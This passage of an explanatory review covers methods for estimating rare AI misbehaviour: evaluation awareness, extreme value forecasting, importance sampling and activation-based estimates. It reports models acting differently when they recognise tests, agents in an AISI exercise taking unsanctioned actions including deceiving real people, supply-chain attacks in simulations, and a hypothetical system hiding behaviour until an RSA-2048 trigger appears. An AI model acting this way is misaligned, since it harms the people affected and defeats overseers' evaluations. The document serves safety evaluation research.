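Estimates are also very imprecise for behaviors near the lowest frequency a test can detect. A single incident in 200,000 replies is compatible, at the 95% level, with any true frequency from about one in 8 million to one in 36,000. If there are no incidents, the true frequency could still be as high as about one in 67,000, by the rule of three.

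Discovering a new misbehavior takes more incidents than measuring a known one, because it requires recognizing a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. They also wanted at most a 5% chance that any of up to ten new types would appear less often than that. With 700,000 replies, these conditions require a frequency of at least one in 35,000, or about 20 expected incidents. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new types, which under these assumptions rules out only those more common than one in 35,000.

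Suppose that one in 100,000 of the pharmacy's messages is a double-dose question, and that the new assistant recommends an extra dose in one of every hundred answers to them. The dangerous advice would then occur once in 10 million messages. A replay of a million messages would include about ten double-dose questions but would have a 90% chance of containing no dangerous answer. A service that handled 100 million messages a day would give that advice about ten times daily. OpenAI accepts that failures this rare need other methods, such as adversarial testing. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterward.

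### When a model recognizes a test

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently in a test than in use. Suppose the pharmacy assistant refers every dose question to a pharmacist when the message looks like an exam question, but answers from the leaflet when it looks like an ordinary customer's. An observer who had studied its test answers would predict a referral every time, which would be right for every test item but wrong for nearly every customer. In the weighted sum for the simulation score, the region of test-like messages has a weight of almost 1 in the test and almost 0 in use, so adding more items of the same kind would not reveal the problem. The assistant might have learned this behavior without any intent to deceive, if caution earned more reward during training on questions in that format.

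This requires evaluation awareness, which means a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that it is being tested. To measure the ability, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of the model's work and classify each as real use or evaluation. The copies labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests, depending on the test. These tests included competition mathematics problems and software repair tasks. The copies relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a standard name. Many of the real conversations they mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

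Williams and colleagues also looked for reasoning about graders or oversight. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 76% of those from tests for cheating on tasks. According to a monitor that read the transcripts, such reasoning influenced the model's decisions far more in these tests than in replayed conversations.

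The replay in this comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, so its new replies followed its own earlier ones. A candidate model's replies would instead follow its predecessor's. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can matter. Every judge model rated coding conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those with other models. Regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect of which model had written the original conversation. The close match between 5.4% and 5.1% may therefore not hold for every pair of models.

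Their September 2026 study, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is also the latest independent measurement of models' ability to tell evaluations from real use. Twelve models each judged 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models tested from each of three companies, the newest scored highest. Replacing tests that today's models recognize may therefore help only temporarily.

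Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results show how well models can recognize a test, not how often they do so unprompted. Reading a model's reasoning can miss cases of recognition, because a model may detect the difference without writing it down. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple linear classifier separated test prompts from WildChat prompts using the activations of every model studied, regardless of size or architecture.

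Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in compliance between contexts, and another in which a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on its behavior. By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how a model's own values bias its answers, and found that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. A test that made its purpose obvious would therefore have underestimated the problem.

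Replayed conversations look natural but seldom include rare, high-stakes inputs. Testers can write scenarios with as many of these inputs as they need, but models often recognize these scenarios as tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Unusual conditions

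In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described AI agents behaving in ways that testers had not foreseen, under conditions far from ordinary use. AISI had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations on the internet, including attempts to deceive people. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of resulting harm outside the test, partly because people noticed and rejected what the agents were trying to do.

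AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters, a combination the public does not get. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. The error cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not expect behavior this extensive or severe from the new ones.

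Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but that rate can't be assumed to hold in other settings. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it cannot estimate how likely such behavior is under other conditions. It is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. If they thought the exercise was fictional, evaluation awareness may have made their behavior worse, whereas in *Value Leakage* it made the models look better.

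AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but the behavior could still be common under the right conditions. Suppose an agent oversteps in 8% of tasks that combine a nearly impossible goal with broad access, and one in 10 million tasks is of this kind. It would overstep once in about 125 million tasks, and a replay of a million tasks would almost certainly miss it. If companies began giving agents such work regularly and it rose to 1% of all tasks, the agent would overstep once in 1,250 tasks, with no change in the model.

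OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In it, Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because the internal tasks show how Astra handles the work that OpenAI's staff usually give it, while AISI's simulations concentrate on situations that are probably rare in that work. Someone who expected Astra to behave better than Sol, based on the internal tasks, would have made the wrong prediction for AISI's simulations.

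## Finding and estimating behaviors too rare to sample

If the pharmacy assistant recommends an extra dose only once in 10 million messages, replaying old conversations is an impractical way to measure how often this happens. For behaviors this rare, researchers have tried extrapolating from near misses, deliberately oversampling dangerous inputs and then correcting for the oversampling, and estimating the risk from the numbers a model computes internally.

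### Extrapolating from near misses

A single reply either recommends an extra dose or doesn't. If the assistant answers the same message many times, the share of replies that recommend one gives a graded measure of risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a message's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that a reply to it shows a certain behavior. A message with a p of 0.001 will usually pass a test that collects one reply, but its p is a sign that some other message may have a much higher one.

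Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few messages with the highest elicitation probabilities. A tester with 1,000 messages can observe the value that only one message in 1,000 exceeds, but needs the value that only one in 100,000 exceeds. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, it implies that the highest scores follow one of three patterns. In the pattern they expect, the logarithm of the share of messages scoring above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. The slope a is negative because fewer messages reach higher scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

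To read a forecast off the line, let Q be the score that only one message in n exceeds:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b) / a

The last line of the paper's derivation has log n − b in the brackets, which does not follow from the previous line and is probably a mistake. Reversing the conversion gives the forecast elicitation probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the pharmacy tests 1,000 messages and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.1% for the top message in 100 and 1% for the top message in 1,000. With natural logarithms, a is about −5.68 and b about −15.58. For n = 100,000, Q is about −0.72 and p about 13%. The worst of 100,000 messages would then draw the dangerous advice in about one reply in eight, compared with about one in a hundred for the worst message in the test. The formula as printed would have given a p of 99%.

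### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written requests for each. To save computation, most of the experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling any replies. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

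These worst-query forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute difference between forecast and truth was below 0.02, so the large misses mostly involved very small probabilities.

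The forecasts underestimated the worst case 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which treats −log p as log-normal and fits that curve to every message in the test, did so 72% of the time. Ordinary messages dominate that fit, so the baseline extrapolates from average behavior to the extremes.

In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword from the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested harmless prompts that set an assistant up for work in sales, medicine and other fields, and forecast the highest probability that any of them would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. The average absolute error of these forecasts was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

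A deployment can be risky even if each message carries little risk. If each of 100,000 messages has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing the dangerous advice, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data.

This method assumes that test and deployment messages come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of messages, and they warn that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. Even if the distributions match, the estimate may be wrong, because a random sample of 1,000 messages will probably contain no double-dose question. The ten highest scores would then come from other kinds of message, and the line would describe how the risk grows among those.

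### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for rare failures. In red teaming, people or other models write inputs meant to make a system misbehave, and automated methods can alter a prompt word by word to make a chosen output more likely. When a search succeeds, developers have an actual failure to study and train against.

Finding a failure by search does not show how often it would occur. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by looking among the wrong kinds of input or stopping too early. A search might discover that a long string of punctuation makes a pharmacy's AI assistant recommend an extra dose, but miss that the assistant also fails when a customer writes that she took her tablets twice.

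Forecasts can help direct a search. In 223 comparisons, Jones and colleagues used theirs to predict whether many prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a more expensive one would include a worse prompt, given a fixed budget. Using the forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

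### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns a search into an estimate. The tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes the behavior common, then gives each input less weight the more it was oversampled. Let p(x) now be the probability of input x in real use, q(x) its probability in the test, and B(x) equal 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it does not. Then

Σ p(x) B(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × B(x)

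The left side is the frequency of the behavior in use. The right side is an average over test inputs, with each occurrence weighted by the density ratio p(x)/q(x). The two are equal if the test can include every input on which the behavior occurs in use.

Suppose a stratified test oversamples double-dose questions, so that they make up half of 1,000 test messages but only one message in 100,000 in use. To correct for the oversampling, each of these questions has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If the assistant recommends an extra dose in reply to five of these 500 questions, the estimated frequency in use is 5 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in 10 million. Plain sampling would need about 50 million messages to find five such replies.

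The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the tester guesses which messages lead the assistant to give the advice. If the assistant also gave it in reply to one in a million other messages, the 500 routine items would almost certainly include none of those messages, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of about eleven. If one of the 500 did draw the advice, it would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to one in 500.

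Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested automatic ways of choosing q. They used small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. The behavior was choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings from eight sources, such as English words or fragments of computer code, with every position drawn independently. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

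One of Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers calculates how much each possible input token would raise the target's score, then makes the helpful tokens more common. It treats each position separately, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score. The first sampler did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both beat their methods based on the models' activations, and all but the crudest of those methods clearly beat plain sampling.

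### Rare replies to a single message

A model that samples its replies at random may give a dangerous reply to a message it usually handles well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. When each model always chose its most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When each model's replies were sampled 10,000 times per question, Llama answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. Testing one reply per question therefore made the two models look equally safe when they were not.

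Collecting 10,000 replies to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They shifted a model's internal activations in a direction associated with unsafe answers, which made harmful replies more common, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives dangerous advice in one reply out of 10,000 and the altered version does so in one out of ten. If each dangerous reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered version, it gets a weight of 0.001. Among 500 replies from the altered version, about 50 would be dangerous, and the estimated rate for the original would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

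The altered model has to stay close to the original, or a few replies with very large weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the two models' probabilities for each next token, or had the altered model write only the opening of a reply and the original finish it. They matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Knowing exactly how often the assistant gives bad advice in reply to one customer's message may therefore help little in predicting its reply to the next customer, who asks the same thing in other words. They conclude that estimates for single questions poorly predict behavior in deployment, and they use extreme value theory to extend the estimates to questions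 they had not tested.

### Estimates from internal activations

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a companion piece to Wu and Hilton's paper, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that code's probability, 1 in 2^256.

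Wu and Hilton's main attempt to estimate a probability without finding an example is quadratic logit decomposition. It uses the activations that the model's last step converts into a score for every possible next token. The method splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines every first part with every second part. With n real inputs, this yields n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

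Suppose a token appears only when two internal features are both strong, and each is strong on one input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains about ten where the first feature is strong and ten where the second is, but probably none where both are. Pairing every sampled value of the first feature with every sampled value of the second gives 100 million combinations. Both features are strong in about 10 × 10 of them, which gives an estimate of one in a million. This estimate is correct if the features are independent, but if they tend to be strong together, the true probability could be as high as one in 1,000. Even uncorrelated features can depend on each other, especially at extreme values.

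Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced recombination with multilevel splitting, which treats a rare event as a series of more common ones. Their score s is the amount by which the target token's score exceeds that of its closest rival, so the token appears when s reaches zero. For thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

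The method starts with a population of typical activations and discards those that score below a first threshold. It copies the survivors to restore the population, nudges the copies at random and rejects any nudge that takes a copy back below the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the population survives each of six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million, and a population of 1,000 has about 100 survivors in each round.

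To keep the nudged activations realistic, Parulekar and Liu favor those that are probable under a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. If that distribution is wrong at the extremes, the estimate will be wrong too. Some of these activations may also be ones that no input can produce, in which case the method measures the risk of behavior that cannot occur.

### When an underestimate costs more

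Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's test and found that the ranking depended on how they penalized errors. Wu and Hilton's penalty, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

D = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

where t is the true probability and e the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high only 1.4. By contrast, squaring the error in the base-10 logarithm gives 1 for both.

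Suppose one method always estimates ten times too high, while another estimates five times too high on half the tokens and five times too low on the rest. The first has the lower average loss under Itakura–Saito (1.4 versus 1.6), but the second has the lower average squared logarithmic error (0.49 versus 1).

In the experiment, quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens, so it beat splitting when underestimates were penalized heavily. With equal penalties, splitting had the lower loss for the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods were about equal for the two-layer model. A developer checking for a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but a pharmacy that must pay someone to investigate every alarm may not.

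The importance samplers often failed to find any trigger for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this problem in their comparison by rescaling each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. This may partly explain why their samplers did better. For the rarest tokens, even the "true" probabilities are rough, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

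All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, using random strings as inputs and single tokens as outputs. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could block it. A real assistant's dangerous outputs are whole paragraphs or series of actions.

### Models that testers can only query

Most users of a commercial model can't see its activations. In September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied splitting to prompts instead of activations in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They drew 200 random numbers and turned them into a 40-token prompt using a small language model's vocabulary. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, so a tester can vary the prompts that draw the worst responses and keep the variants that draw even worse ones.

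The behaviors studied were extremely long replies and endless repetition, both easy to measure from the text alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of the first 1,000 replies exceeded 878 tokens. Over the next two rounds, that cutoff rose to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last round, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and plain sampling with the same number would be expected to find only about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimated probability was 1.3%, and in nearly all of these cases the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

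These probabilities apply only to prompts generated in this way. For one of NVIDIA's models, the estimate fell from 54.5% to 0.93% when a different small model generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled comparisons between models, not rates to expect in deployment. They checked the method against plain sampling in four configurations and claim accuracy only for probabilities in the range those checks covered.

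### From named behaviors to wrong predictions

All these methods estimate how often a behavior occurs that somebody has already named. In a forward-simulation test, the event of interest is that the simulator's prediction h(x) differs from the system's output f(x). Its probability is 1 − S, which plain sampling usually measures well enough. Rare-event methods would be useful for the small share of those errors that matter most:

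C(x) = 1 if h(x) ≠ f(x) and the error would do serious harm, and 0 otherwise

The methods' definitions allow the event to be a simulator's wrong prediction. Wu and Hilton note that the event can depend on another model's output, such as GPT-4's answer when asked whether a piece of code contains bugs, so it could also depend on a simulator's prediction. But none of these papers estimates the probability of a wrong prediction, and doing so would raise several practical problems.

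A person who took ten seconds per prediction would need over 1,300 years to check an estimate on 4.3 billion inputs, the number Wu and Hilton used. The simulator would therefore have to be a model, and the estimate would describe that model's mistakes, which may differ a good deal from a person's.

The tester would also have to specify the input distribution. Importance sampling needs p(x), the probability of each message in use, and a log of past messages does not give probabilities for messages nobody has sent yet. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the distribution. The pharmacy could train one on its log and use it to compute the probability of any message. The estimate would then apply to the messages that this model tends to generate. If the model almost never generated messages about tablets taken twice, those messages would barely affect the estimate.

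Extrapolation and splitting need a graded measure of how close an input comes to the event. An obvious candidate is the probability that a reply differs from the prediction. If the observer predicts a referral and the assistant refers the customer in 90% of its replies, that probability is 0.1. However, if the observer mispredicts six messages in a thousand, several of the ten highest probabilities will already be near 1, which leaves nothing to extrapolate. The tester would have to measure only harmful differences, which someone would have to define in advance. The probability might also jump from near 0 to near 1, with no intermediate values to warn the tester. For example, the observer may be right about every customer who missed a tablet and wrong about every customer who took two.

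Activation-based methods are difficult to apply here because the event to be estimated changes with the prediction. Wu and Hilton's target token is the same for every input, so one fixed set of activations produces it. In a simulation test, the same reply, such as a referral, can be expected after one message and unexpected after another, so the estimate would have to cover the activations of the system and the simulator together.

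The existing methods could still support a broad prediction without a simulator. For example, if a reliable estimate put the frequency of the assistant recommending an extra dose below one in a billion, we could predict that it won't give that advice.

### The case for estimating without an example

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior even when nobody can produce an instance of it. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers who train against the failures found by a red team remain exposed to users who try other inputs, to attackers with more resources, and to a system that behaves well when it detects signs of a test. The paper adds that even a red team that has found nothing has some small chance of succeeding on its next attempt, and that the network's structure may contain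 evidence about how large that chance is.

Suppose that an output counts as catastrophic only if 20 features inside the network are all strong at once, and that each is strong on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

The estimates might not need to be accurate. A system that only pretended to be safe would probably sometimes misjudge whether it was being tested, and so would take catastrophic actions more often than a safe one. Telling the two apart would require noticing that the system takes such actions deliberately under some conditions, which is easier than calculating how often a safe system takes them by mistake.

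The center illustrates its approach with a method that models the activations one layer at a time, though it considers this method fundamentally flawed. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes/no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that doesn't track how the first answer was computed will treat the two answers as separate coin flips and estimate that they match half the time. A simulation test also compares two computations on the same input, so this method might estimate that a perfect simulator is wrong on half of all yes/no questions.

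### Whether this is feasible

In *Low Probability Estimation*, a former researcher at the center calls the task "an extremely hard, potentially impossible problem". The author asks how to estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". The text could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and a useful method would have to add up all their probabilities.

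Another objection is that the probability of a rare behavior can depend on how people write, and the network may contain no information about that. Suppose a system misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three should coincide about eight times in a trillion prompts. If they always occur together, they coincide twice in 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. According to the author, the center replies that an estimate only needs to reflect the model's own knowledge, but after a year there the author still could not explain what that meant.

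A system could also wait for a signal that no tester can produce. In an example credited to Paul Christiano, a system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody can yet factor. Any input distribution a tester writes today gives the right factors an extremely small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of misbehavior would be reassuringly low. The center concedes that its methods would miss some such cases unless the estimate could draw on everything the system knows about its future inputs.

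The author also notes that activation-based methods performed worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu have since weakened that point, though only on the same small models. They also cite *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), whose method uses no samples and can outperform sampling on rare events. However, it applies to simple networks with random weights, and training gives a network structure that random weights lack. Neither result addresses the objection about correlations in real inputs.

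The author is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a training signal. An attacker would propose input distributions with high estimated risk, and developers would train the system to lower it. The estimate could differ from the true probability as long as lowering it also lowered the real risk, but the author worries that training could exploit errors in the estimate instead. Training against an estimated rate of harmful mispredictions would carry the same danger. For example, if the estimate treated the assistant and its simulator as independent, training could lower it by making both give the same answer to nearly everything, whether or not that answer suited the customer.
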